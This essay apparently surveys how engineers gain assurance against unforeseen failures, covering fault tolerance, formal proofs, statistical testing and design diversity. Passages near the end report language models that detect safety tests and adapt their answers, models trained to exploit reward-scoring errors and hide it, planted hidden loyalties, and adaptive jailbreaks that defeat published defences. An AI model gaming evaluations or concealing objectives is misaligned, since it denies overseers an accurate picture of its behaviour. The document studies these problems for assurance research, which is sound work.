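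A weaker assumption holds at least as often as a stronger one, so "a faulty unit may do anything" has better coverage than "a faulty unit stops". But tolerating faults under the weaker assumption requires more units, and more units have more faults in total. Powell gives the example of a ten-hour mission using units that fail once every five years on average. Two units can tolerate one fault, and three can tolerate two, if faulty units always stop. Any other kind of fault brings these systems down. Four units can tolerate one fault of any kind. The table gives the approximate chance of system failure for each arrangement, calculated from his figures.

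| Share of faults in which the unit just stops | Two units | Three units | Four units, one may do anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 99.99% | 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 99.9999% | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

At 99%, the four-unit system is clearly the safest, and three units are less safe than two because the third is another unit that might misbehave. At 99.99%, both smaller systems are safer than the four-unit one. The system with the weakest assumption is therefore not always the safest. To choose between them, an engineer needs to know how often faulty units do something other than stop, and she may have few records of such faults.

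Experienced designers can misjudge how likely a failure is. In the talk *Murphy Was an Optimist*, Driscoll, an engineer at the aerospace company Honeywell, complains that designers call a failure "not credible" when it is far more likely than the requirements allow. Kopetz (2004) asks about the assumption coverage, the probability that a design's assumptions hold, when designers use fewer than 3k + 1 units to tolerate k faults.

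The table also assumes that units fail independently. Even a rare common cause could wipe out the three-unit system's advantage in the bottom row. Kopetz warns about shared power supplies, oscillators and earthing, any of which could be such a cause. Castro and Liskov assume independence too, and they say that making this plausible against an attacker requires each copy to run different software on a different operating system, with a different password and a different administrator. So the Byzantine guarantee covers anything f parts may do, but engineers may still need design diversity to justify the limit f.

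### Recovering from any state

A self-stabilising system returns to correct operation from any state, however it got there. Dijkstra (1974) proposed this definition in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control* and gave three examples.

In a small version of his first example, three computers, A, B and C, sit in a ring and share a printer that only one may use at a time. Each stores the number 0, 1 or 2, and can read its own number and that of the computer before it. A has the turn when its number equals C's, and ends its turn by adding 1, or going from 2 back to 0. B has the turn when its number differs from A's, and ends its turn by copying A's number. C does the same with B's number.

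If all three start at 0, only A has the turn. A changes its number to 1, which gives B the turn. B then copies the 1, which gives C the turn, and so on around the ring. If a power surge changes the numbers to 0, 2 and 1, B and C both have the turn, so both may try to print. If B moves first, the numbers become 0, 0 and 1, and only C has the turn. If C moves first, they become 0, 2 and 2, and only B has the turn. Either way, the ring is working correctly again after one move.

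Larger rings recover too, provided there are at least as many possible numbers as computers. At least one number is then missing from all the computers other than A. Those computers can only copy, so only A can introduce that number. They eventually run out of differences to copy, so A keeps getting turns and counts up until it reaches the missing number. A cannot move again until this number has spread to every other computer, and at that point only A has the turn.

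The guarantee holds whether a power surge, a bug or an attacker changed the numbers, as long as the rules themselves stay intact and the disturbances stop for long enough for the system to recover. If B breaks and never copies A's number, the turn stops moving around the ring. The guarantee also sets no limit on the harm done before the system recovers, which may be acceptable when two computers print over each other but not when two trains enter the same stretch of track.

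Dijkstra says the crucial discovery was that the machines in the ring could not all be identical. In the example, A follows a different rule from B and C, and A's rule starts each new round. This difference is not meant to make failures independent, and if A fails, B and C cannot replace it.

### Variants that no single attack can capture

Diversity can itself provide a guarantee when designers choose the differences between parts to defeat a particular kind of attack. Cox, Evans and colleagues do this in *N-Variant Systems* (2006) by running two or more variants of a program, all generated automatically from the original. The system sends every input to all the variants, and a monitor checks for differences in their behaviour.

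Suppose one variant uses only memory addresses below 1,000 and the other uses only addresses from 1,000 upwards. On ordinary inputs, both do the same thing. An attacker who finds a bug may be able to make the program write to address 500. The write succeeds in the first variant, but the address is invalid in the second, so the operating system reports an error and the monitor stops both. If the attacker chooses address 1,500, the error occurs in the first variant instead.

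This defence works even if the programmers do not know which bug let the attacker in and the attacker knows how the variants differ. Earlier defences rearranged a program's memory at random and kept the arrangement secret, but attackers found ways to discover it.

Cox and colleagues need two properties to prove the guarantee. Normal equivalence means that the variants stay in matching states as long as nothing is wrong. Detection means that any attack of the chosen kind that takes over one variant puts another into a state that the monitor recognises as an alarm. They concede that it is probably infeasible to prove normal equivalence fully for real systems, or to check it completely during operation, so they rely on a partial argument and partial checks. Even ordinary differences in timing could make the variants diverge without an attack.

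The guarantee also covers only the chosen kind of attack. Separating the addresses does not stop an attacker who doesn't need to specify an address. Cox and colleagues use a different variation against attacks that insert new code, and *Security through Redundant Data Diversity* (Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, 2008) presents another against attacks that corrupt data. Someone still has to list what attackers might do, but not the bugs that would allow it.

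Another approach is to run existing programs written by different organisations, such as two web servers, and compare their responses. Cox and colleagues note that this may catch attacks on a program's higher-level logic, which their own method can miss. But it works only if the servers happen to respond differently to an attack, and they also respond differently to some harmless requests.

With only two variants, the monitor cannot identify the correct one, so it restarts them from a known good state. Cox and colleagues count it as a success if an attack that could have stolen data only shuts down the service. That is reasonable for many websites but not for an aircraft's flight controls.

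### Acting only when every hypothesis agrees

A learning system can also stop when its own hypotheses conflict. It keeps every hypothesis that it still rates as credible and acts only if they all support the same action. Otherwise it does something known to be safe, such as asking a person.

Suppose a robot sorts mushrooms using ten hypotheses about which mushrooms are edible, and one hypothesis is correct. If all ten classify a mushroom as edible, the correct one does too, so the robot can safely accept it. If the hypotheses disagree, the robot asks an expert, whose answer rules out at least one of them. The robot will therefore ask at most nine times and never accept a poisonous mushroom.

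If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, the robot can never rule out a hypothesis for certain, so it needs a cut-off. Suppose the robot updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, starts with probability w on the true hypothesis, and ignores any hypothesis whose probability is δw or less. The chance that it ever ignores the true hypothesis is then at most δ. This is because the expected value of the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's probability never rises as evidence comes in, so the chance that the reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.

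This guarantee makes the robot cautious. If w and δ are both 1%, the robot must consider every hypothesis with a probability above 0.01%. There could be almost 10,000 of these, and any one of them could prevent it from acting.

The guarantee also requires the truth to be among the hypotheses. If the robot has never considered that a harmless species might absorb poison from polluted soil, its hypotheses may all agree and be wrong. The designers could add the hypothesis "any mushroom might be poisonous for an unknown reason", but then the robot would never accept any mushroom, just as no airspeed voter works if "anything may happen".

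Finally, the system needs a safe state. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failed train, which can stop and leave service. Powell describes PADRE, a railway automation system with two self-checking channels and a relay that can exclude one of them. Its designers used separate timing assumptions for safety and availability. Keeping the trains running depended on messages eventually arriving on time, but safety did not. An airliner cannot stop in flight, so its designers cannot separate safety from continued operation in the same way.

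### Designing the failure out

Sometimes engineers can remove the thing that might fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) describes a computer that checks passwords. If the computer stores the passwords in a file, an attacker may read the file. The programmer can encrypt it, but the computer then has to store the key somewhere, and the attacker may find that too.

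She could encrypt the key with a second key, and so on until there are seven keys in seven places. An attacker with an independent one-in-ten chance of finding each key would find all seven only one time in ten million. But an attacker who has found two has probably discovered how to read the disk directly, and can read the other five the same way. The code added to hide the extra keys might even contain the bug that lets him in.

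A better solution is to store a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. When someone types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. It never stores the password itself, so an attacker cannot read it from the disk by any method, including those nobody has thought of. One drawback is that the computer can no longer remind users of forgotten passwords.

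Removing a failure is especially valuable against attackers, because a low probability of accidental failure gives little protection against them. Yudkowsky imagines a system that receives one kilobyte of input at a time, so there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of these make it misbehave. A random input would practically never be one of them, but an attacker who understands the system might find one. The assumption that no harmful input will arrive could therefore have coverage close to 1 against accidents and close to 0 against an attack.

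Even with hashing, a user may choose "password" as her password, an attacker may read it from memory as she types it, or the hash function may have a secret weakness. Yudkowsky therefore recommends also protecting the file. He accepts redundancy as a fallback so long as it does not make the system harder to understand or easier to attack, but he wants at least one defence that should hold by itself. Twenty amateur codes applied one after another are no substitute, and he expects an intern at the US National Security Agency could break them all in an afternoon.

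Yudkowsky presents the difference as one between anticipating attacks and making fewer assumptions. The number of assumptions probably matters less than how well people have tested them. The safety of a hash depends on mathematics that many cryptographers have tried to break, whereas only one programmer may have examined the code that hides a key. Yudkowsky concedes something similar when he says that two true assumptions are better than one false one.

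In Powell's hardware example, a system whose processors share a network relies on the assumption that the network works. If each processor instead has its own private links, and engineers treat those links as part of the processor, a broken link counts as a processor fault. The system still has to tolerate enough faulty processors, but the engineers no longer need a separate assumption about the network.

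Yudkowsky applies the same approach to advanced AI. To guard against a system improving itself dangerously fast overnight, he would have it measure its own improvement and suspend itself after a set amount until a programmer has checked it. This removes the need to estimate how fast the system can improve. He would also have it use only methods that an operator has approved, so that safety does not depend on the operator listing the dangerous ones or forbidding them in time. But the measurement has to be accurate, and the operator has to recognise a dangerous method when asked to approve it.

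### What a proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking each step, to show that a program meets its specification. A proof can cover every input, even when there are too many to test. For example, a proof about a program that adds two 64-bit numbers can cover every possible pair by reasoning from the rules of addition.

The specification still has to require the right thing. Suppose it says that a program must take a list of numbers and return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The specification should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each appearing the same number of times, but a proof checker would not detect that this requirement is missing.

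A proof also depends on a model of whatever runs the program. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that the C code of seL4, the central part of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof ruled out whole classes of programming error, including the buffer overflows that attackers often exploit. But Klein's team assumed that the hardware worked and that there were no mistakes in the compiler, start-up code, handwritten assembly code or cache management. For some processors, researchers later extended the proof to the compiled program, so they no longer had to trust the compiler. They still had to assume that the hardware behaved as they had modelled it.

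Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for the effects of such assumptions in a 2017 study of three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. The bugs were in parts that the developers had assumed were correct, namely the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code that connected each system to its surroundings. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. Three research prototypes are too few to estimate how common such bugs are in other verified systems.

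AI systems that write proofs could make verification much less work. Users don't need to trust these systems, because a small, well-tested program can check each proof. But if the specification requires only that a program return a list in ascending order, an AI system that writes both the program and the proof might write one that always returns the empty list, because that is the easiest program to prove correct. If proofs become easier to produce, the specification could be left as the main bottleneck. AI could also help with specifications, for instance by showing people strange programs that their specification allows, but people would still have to recognise what was wrong with those programs.

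### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this approach to AI under the name "Guaranteed Safe AI". In their framework, a world model describes how an AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

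Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals "speculative". They argue that preventing faults requires a thorough understanding of a system and its surroundings, which is currently infeasible for machine learning because developers arrive at a system's behaviour by experiment and cannot see clearly how it works inside. They therefore prefer to guard the AI component with simpler systems.

Their objection is strongest against a plan to prove that a large neural network will always behave well. It is weaker if the verifier checks only what the network produces. For example, a network might propose a flight route along with a proof that the aircraft will have enough fuel and stay clear of mountains. The verifier could check that proof without knowing how the network found the route.

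The world model is harder to defend. If it leaves out volcanic ash, the checker may approve a route through an ash cloud. The designers could allow for unknown causes by assuming that the engines lose at most half their power, but they would have to justify that limit, and the engines on the British Airways flight lost all their power.

Bloomfield and Rushby's guards have a related weakness. A guard on a self-driving car has to locate other vehicles, which they acknowledge is difficult without machine learning. If the guard's camera and the car's own camera both fail to detect a white lorry against a bright sky, the guard will not brake.

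## What can testing say about failures that have not yet appeared?

A proof applies to a model of a system, whereas a test runs the system itself. The tester doesn't have to predict what will go wrong, so long as she can recognise a failure when it happens. If volcanic ash had been common on air routes in the 1970s, routine flying would have exposed the engines' weakness to it, even if no one had thought of it first. But tests cover only some of the situations a system will meet, so the tester has to infer what failures are still to come from those she has seen, or from having seen none.

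### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes n independent tests, each with the same probability p of failure. The chance of passing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is small if p is large. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would make a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

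p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an engineer who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. This means that a system that fails more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. The probability that her claim is true is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what she had reason to believe before testing.

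After n demands without a failure, a tester can claim with 99% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below about 4.6/n. In the example from Littlewood's *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (2007), 4,602 demands without a failure support a bound of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. The same tests support a bound of 1 in 2,000 at 90% confidence. Any claim can be made at some level of confidence, so Littlewood asks his audience whether they would fly in a plane if the regulator were 0.1% confident in its flight software.

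Drug companies face the same problem when a side effect never appears in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require companies to use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the risk. If the side effect doesn't appear in a trial of 300 patients, the trial can therefore rule out only risks above 1%. Regulatory guidance also applies the rule to some side effects that people report only after a drug goes on sale, which can make a rare effect look more common than it is.

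### A billion hours

If a system runs continuously, t hours without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/t failures per hour. The table shows how long the tests would have to last to support different claims.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 13 days |
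| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The usual limit for catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems is one in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a calculation that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. They conclude that no existing method could show that complex software met this limit before it went into service. Even if the software did meet the limit, its designers would not know until it had been in use for a very long time.

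In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) reach the same conclusion for a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure if they ran one copy of the software, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

They also considered whether testers could fix each bug as they found it and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But by then it would fail so rarely that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

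Progress slows because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A system with 5,000 such faults would fail about once a year, usually in a way that nobody had seen before.

Testing works better for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testers could check the system against their requirement in about 16 months. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them can't be sped up this way.

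Faster computers have also made it easier to simulate long periods of use. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but point out that other doubts then matter more. The test harness, which imitates the system's surroundings, may be wrong, and so may the oracle, which decides whether each output is correct. They also reject the fixed limits that others have attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect.

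A system may be much more reliable than its tests could show. Littlewood reports a later estimate, from service experience, of about one accident per ten million hours for each software system on an aircraft. Engineers sometimes use redundancy to claim more reliability than tests can show, but they then need evidence about how often the redundant parts fail together.

### What earlier evidence adds

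Bayesian methods let an engineer combine her tests with what she already knew. Suppose she starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, her probability that the system will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, she should therefore expect a 50% chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours, and only a 0.1% chance of another 999,000.

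She might have started with more confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how confident she would have to be beforehand for 1,000 failure-free hours to give her a 50% chance of another million. In one of their examples, she would have to put the chance at 46% before running any tests. The tests raise this by only four percentage points, so she needs a good reason for the 46%.

Her company's record may not be enough. If all n of its earlier projects were reliable enough and she has no other information, the probability that the next one will also be reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the new system still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short, and this assumes that it resembles the earlier ones.

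Evidence that a system contains no faults can help more. Bloomfield and Rushby say, for example, that if an engineer is 95% confident of this after thoroughly examining the design, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. Most of the assurance still comes from the examination. In the worst case, any fault would be just rare enough to have a good chance of escaping the tests, and the engineer's probability of a failure in the next 10n hours would be about 3.6%, compared with 5% without the tests. If she had started only 50% confident, it would be about 40% even after the tests.

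Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest making claims that cover a short period and extending them as experience accumulates. If a new fleet will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to begin with. A first year without failures can support a claim for the second. Early passengers face more uncertainty than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this is ethical if the initial risk is low enough.

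Tests that find no failures can even reduce confidence in a system. In a model that Littlewood describes, an engineer's confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after more than 17,000 such tests. She began with some doubt about the oracle, which judges whether each test passes, and the long run without failures makes her suspect that it would pass anything. She also believes that people who build a bad oracle are more likely to build a bad system. Littlewood is not sure that confidence would fall like this in practice, but he sees no good reason to rule it out.

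### The next new kind of failure

Testers who have found several kinds of failure often want to know whether there are more. They can estimate the probability that the next test will reveal a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If 10,000 runs reveal 40 kinds of failure, 12 of them only once, the estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

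The reason is that if the order of the runs doesn't matter, any of the 10,000 was equally likely to come last. The last run would have revealed a new kind of failure only if no other run had shown the same kind, which is true of 12 runs. The next run should therefore have about a 12 in 10,000 chance of revealing a new kind of failure.

The rule of three gives a lower figure, 3/10,000, but this bounds only the probability of a single kind of failure that the tester named beforehand and never saw. There may be many unseen kinds, and their combined probability can be higher than that of any one kind.

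The Good–Turing estimate doesn't measure severity because it uses only the counts. If all 40 failures are spelling mistakes by a medical chatbot, the next new failure could be another spelling mistake or a recommendation to take a fatal dose. The estimate also doesn't show how many kinds of failure remain, so the 0.12% might consist of a few dozen kinds or many thousands.

Ecologists use Good–Turing to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the same estimate to fuzzers, which test software by feeding it huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. Böhme treats each path through a program as a species, and counts a crash as a separate species even if it happens on a path already seen.

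Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on software that decodes images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which gives an estimated 7 in a million chance that the next input would find something new. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 had appeared once, and the estimate was 8 in ten million. Since no input had crashed the program, any crash would be something new. Böhme therefore uses the estimate as an upper bound on the residual risk, his term for the chance that the next input causes a crash.

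For crashes, the rule of three would give a bound about 30 times lower, because 3 divided by 124.8 million is 2.4 in a hundred million. Böhme's figure is more useful as a measure of how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has not yet explored. It covers only the inputs that this fuzzer could generate from its starting files.

Both calculations also treat the inputs as independent draws from a fixed distribution. Many fuzzers instead concentrate on inputs similar to those that have already found something new, so the chance of finding a particular error can rise during the tests. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out this problem and proposes new estimators to deal with it.

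*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to reports from beta testers, where it estimates how many users will meet a new defect. The "upper bound" holds on average but not in every sample. In simulations of 25 reports from a program with 20 equally common bugs, the estimate was at least as high as the true value only 53% of the time.

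### Behaviours rarer than the sample

An engineer can sometimes learn more by measuring how close each test came to a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues do this by estimating the probability that a language model will give a particular harmful answer to a given query. Researchers can often estimate this probability even if it is one in a billion and the answer never appears. Jones and colleagues use the highest probabilities in a small sample of queries to forecast the highest probabilities in a much larger one.

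Let p be the highest probability, among the sampled queries, that a query produces the harmful answer. The forecasts rely on a pattern in which −ln p falls as a power of the number of queries. Suppose −ln p is 20 for 100 queries and 10 for 10,000, so that it halves with each hundredfold increase. The forecast for a million queries is then 5. The corresponding values of p are about 2 in a billion for 100 queries, 1 in 22,000 for 10,000, and 1 in 150 for a million.

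Jones and colleagues successfully forecast behaviours such as helping users to make dangerous chemicals, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. But they had to specify each behaviour before they could calculate its probability, so the method predicts rare instances of failures that are already listed. It could also miss a group of queries that does not follow the pattern in the sample.

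### When use differs from the tests

All these calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of future use. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that testers have to draw their inputs from the operational profile, which describes how often each situation arises in practice, rather than choose them haphazardly. The same program may be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict one customer's experience from the other's.

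Suppose a share e of future situations is of a kind that never arises in the tests. The system might fail in all of them, so the upper bound on its failure rate after n clean tests becomes roughly e + 3/n. If e is 1%, a million clean tests give a bound of 1.0003%, and another million hardly change it. For the same reason, flying hours in clean air could not put an upper bound on the risk of flying through ash. Conditions can also change inside the system. If a program runs out of memory after 100 days, tests that restart it every morning will never reveal this.

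Attackers also break the assumption, because they look for the rare inputs that random testing misses. Tests against known attacks can be misleading too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, examined 12 defences for language models, most of which had stopped almost all attacks in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

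AI models create a further difficulty because they may act differently when they suspect a test. An engine, by contrast, behaves the same way on a test bench as it would in flight under the same conditions. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found its newer models can often tell when researchers are testing them. Such a model may give the answers it thinks the evaluators expect.

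Suppose a model suspects a test in 95% of cases. If suspicion affects its behaviour, only the other 5% show how it behaves when unsuspecting. Out of 10,000 tests without a failure, that leaves 500, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate instead of 0.03%. This calculation also assumes that the testers know how often the model was suspicious.

Testers can make their simulated tools and data more realistic, so that a model has fewer clues that it is being tested. Developers can also monitor models during real use, but according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

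### Failures hidden from the testers

Researchers can test a system against failures its designers did not prepare for, though not against failures nobody has thought of. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which first appeared in 2019, does this for image classifiers. Designers usually train classifiers to resist small changes to the pixels, so Max Kaufmann and colleagues created 18 attacks of other kinds, including artificial snow and patterns like wood grain. They found that the usual measures of robustness did not capture how well a classifier would cope with these attacks.

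In *Rapid Response* (2024), Alwin Peng and colleagues tried something similar with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. They gave their defences one example of each of several strategies. Their best filter cut the success rate of these strategies more than 240-fold. For unseen variants, the reduction was smaller but still useful, at more than 15-fold.

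Other researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data.

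*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, extends this to 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent audits the models. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples of the behaviour. Some tools that worked well alone did not help the agent.

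These audits are useful for comparing methods, but they are easier than looking for a flaw nobody has conceived of. The auditors know there is something to find, so they have a reason to keep looking, and someone had to think of each flaw to plant it. If an auditor found all 14 kinds of behaviour, and these were a random sample of every kind of flaw a model could have, the 95% upper bound on the share of kinds she would miss would still be 19%. But the sample includes only flaws that researchers thought of, and statistics cannot correct for that.

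Failing a held-out test is therefore more informative than passing one. If a filter cannot stop variants of known jailbreaks, there is little reason to trust it against entirely new ones. But it may stop the variants only because they are so similar to the originals.

A better test would use failures that surprised people. Researchers could give a method only the information available before a certain date and see whether it identifies failures that people discovered later. For example, it would be impressive if a hazard analysis method, using only what was known in 1981, led engineers to ask what volcanic ash would do to all four of an airliner's engines. But the analysis must not draw on knowledge of what happened next, which is difficult to ensure when the accident is famous or when an AI model trained on accounts of it does the analysis. The test also can't include failures that nobody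 has discovered yet.

### Unknown hazards on the road

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, gives carmakers a procedure for dealing with unknown hazards. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken. For instance, a working camera might mistake a stop sign on an advertisement for a real one and cause the car to brake suddenly.

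The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can test known hazardous scenarios directly. To find unknown ones, they may drive long distances on public roads or vary simulated journeys at random. When they find one, they can improve the car or restrict where the function operates. The standard requires them to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but not to find every hazardous scenario. They must also keep looking for new hazards after the car goes on sale.

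Bloomfield and Rushby describe such experiments as "often massive, but still incomplete". They note that critics suggest adding formal methods, which can in principle examine every case within some context. But engineers have to choose that context, so they still need to search for scenarios outside it.

Showing that the remaining risk is low can require a lot of driving. The United States has a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car has no more than one per billion miles, a company would need three billion miles without a fatal accident. A thousand cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would take more than 11 years, and a software update could make the earlier miles less relevant. Companies can learn faster from near misses, because there are more of them, but they must then estimate how many near misses correspond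 to one death. That ratio may not hold for a new kind of hazard, which could kill someone before causing any near misses.

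## Does not knowing the failures favour building the parts differently?

Engineers who can neither list the failures in advance nor test for long enough to encounter them can still build spare parts to different designs. Identical parts share every design fault, including those nobody has found, so using different designs may reduce the number of shared faults. In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) calls diversity "a protection against uncertainty" and observes that engineers use more of it when they are less certain or when a failure would be worse. Nuclear plants, for example, have shutdown rods, boronated water and a concrete containment, which work in different ways.

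The first Ariane 5 rocket, whose main and backup guidance computers were identical, veered off course 39 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996 and broke up. As Downer recounts, the guidance software had produced a number too big for the computer to handle. Both computers shut down within milliseconds of each other. A backup with different software might have carried on, provided its programmers had not made the same mistake.

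### Hard inputs

Suppose that many teams write a program to the same specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of these programs that fail on it. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, built a model around this function, which later writers call the difficulty of the input. If two teams work entirely separately, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². For an input drawn at random from those the system meets in use, the chance that both fail is the average of this square:

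E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the chance that one program fails, so E[θ]² would be the chance that both fail if their failures were independent. Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is positive unless every input is equally hard. In practice some inputs are harder than others, so programs fail together more often than they would if they failed independently, even when the teams never communicate.

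For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.1, and the rest are easy, with θ = 0.0001. The chance that one program fails is

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

and the chance that two fail together is

0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.0001

The pair fails one-eleventh as often as one program, but about eighty times as often as it would if the programs failed independently. When the first program fails, there is a 91% chance that the input was hard. This raises the second program's chance of failing on that input from 0.11% to about 9%.

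Physical parts behave similarly, with operating conditions in place of inputs. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of two emergency cooling pumps of the same type. If one fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, some conditions stop both pumps and the rest stop neither, so the second pump adds nothing. Volcanic ash came close to this worst case for jet engines.

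Eckhardt and Lee also considered larger systems that take a majority vote. They invented a plausible distribution of difficulty in which a program fails on two in 10,000 inputs on average. If failures were independent, five programs would be enough to bring the system's chance of failure below one in a billion, but in their model it takes seventeen. Adding programs can even make the system less reliable. On an input that 60% of programs get wrong, a vote among three has a 65% chance of being wrong.

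### Using two methods

Teams can also use different methods, such as different programming languages, algorithms or ways of testing. The inputs that are hard for one method may then be easy for another. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to allow for this. If the two methods have difficulties θA and θB, the chance that both programs fail is

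E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

If the second method is as reliable as the first but a different 1% of inputs are hard for it, the chance that both programs fail is about 0.0000002. The table compares this pair with others.

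| Pair of programs | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| Two identical copies | 0.0011 |
| Same method, separate teams | 0.0001 |
| Two methods that share a tenth of their hard inputs | 0.00001 |
| Any two programs that fail independently | 0.0000012 |
| Two methods that share no hard inputs | 0.0000002 |

To do as well as two methods that fail independently, the two methods can share only about 1% of their hard inputs. An engineer would struggle to show that they share so few, because measuring θ for a single input would require many separately written programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, could see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project.

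However, negative covariance is possible. Bishop describes two programs that each had a fault in calculating the same yes-or-no value. One was wrong only when it answered "yes" and the other only when it answered "no", so they could never both be wrong about the same input.

### Choosing without knowing

An engineer who doesn't know where either method fails cannot work out the covariance. But Littlewood and Miller proved a result that she can use anyway. If two programs made by method A would be as reliable together as two made by method B, then one of each is at least as reliable as either pair. The proof starts from the fact that a square is never negative:

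0 ≤ E[(θA − θB)²] = E[θA²] + E[θB²] − 2E[θAθB]

Rearranging this shows that E[θAθB] is at most the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²], so the chance that a mixed pair fails is no higher than the average for the two unmixed pairs. If the engineer suspects one method is better but has no idea which, mixing them is therefore at least as good on average as tossing a coin to choose one method for both parts.

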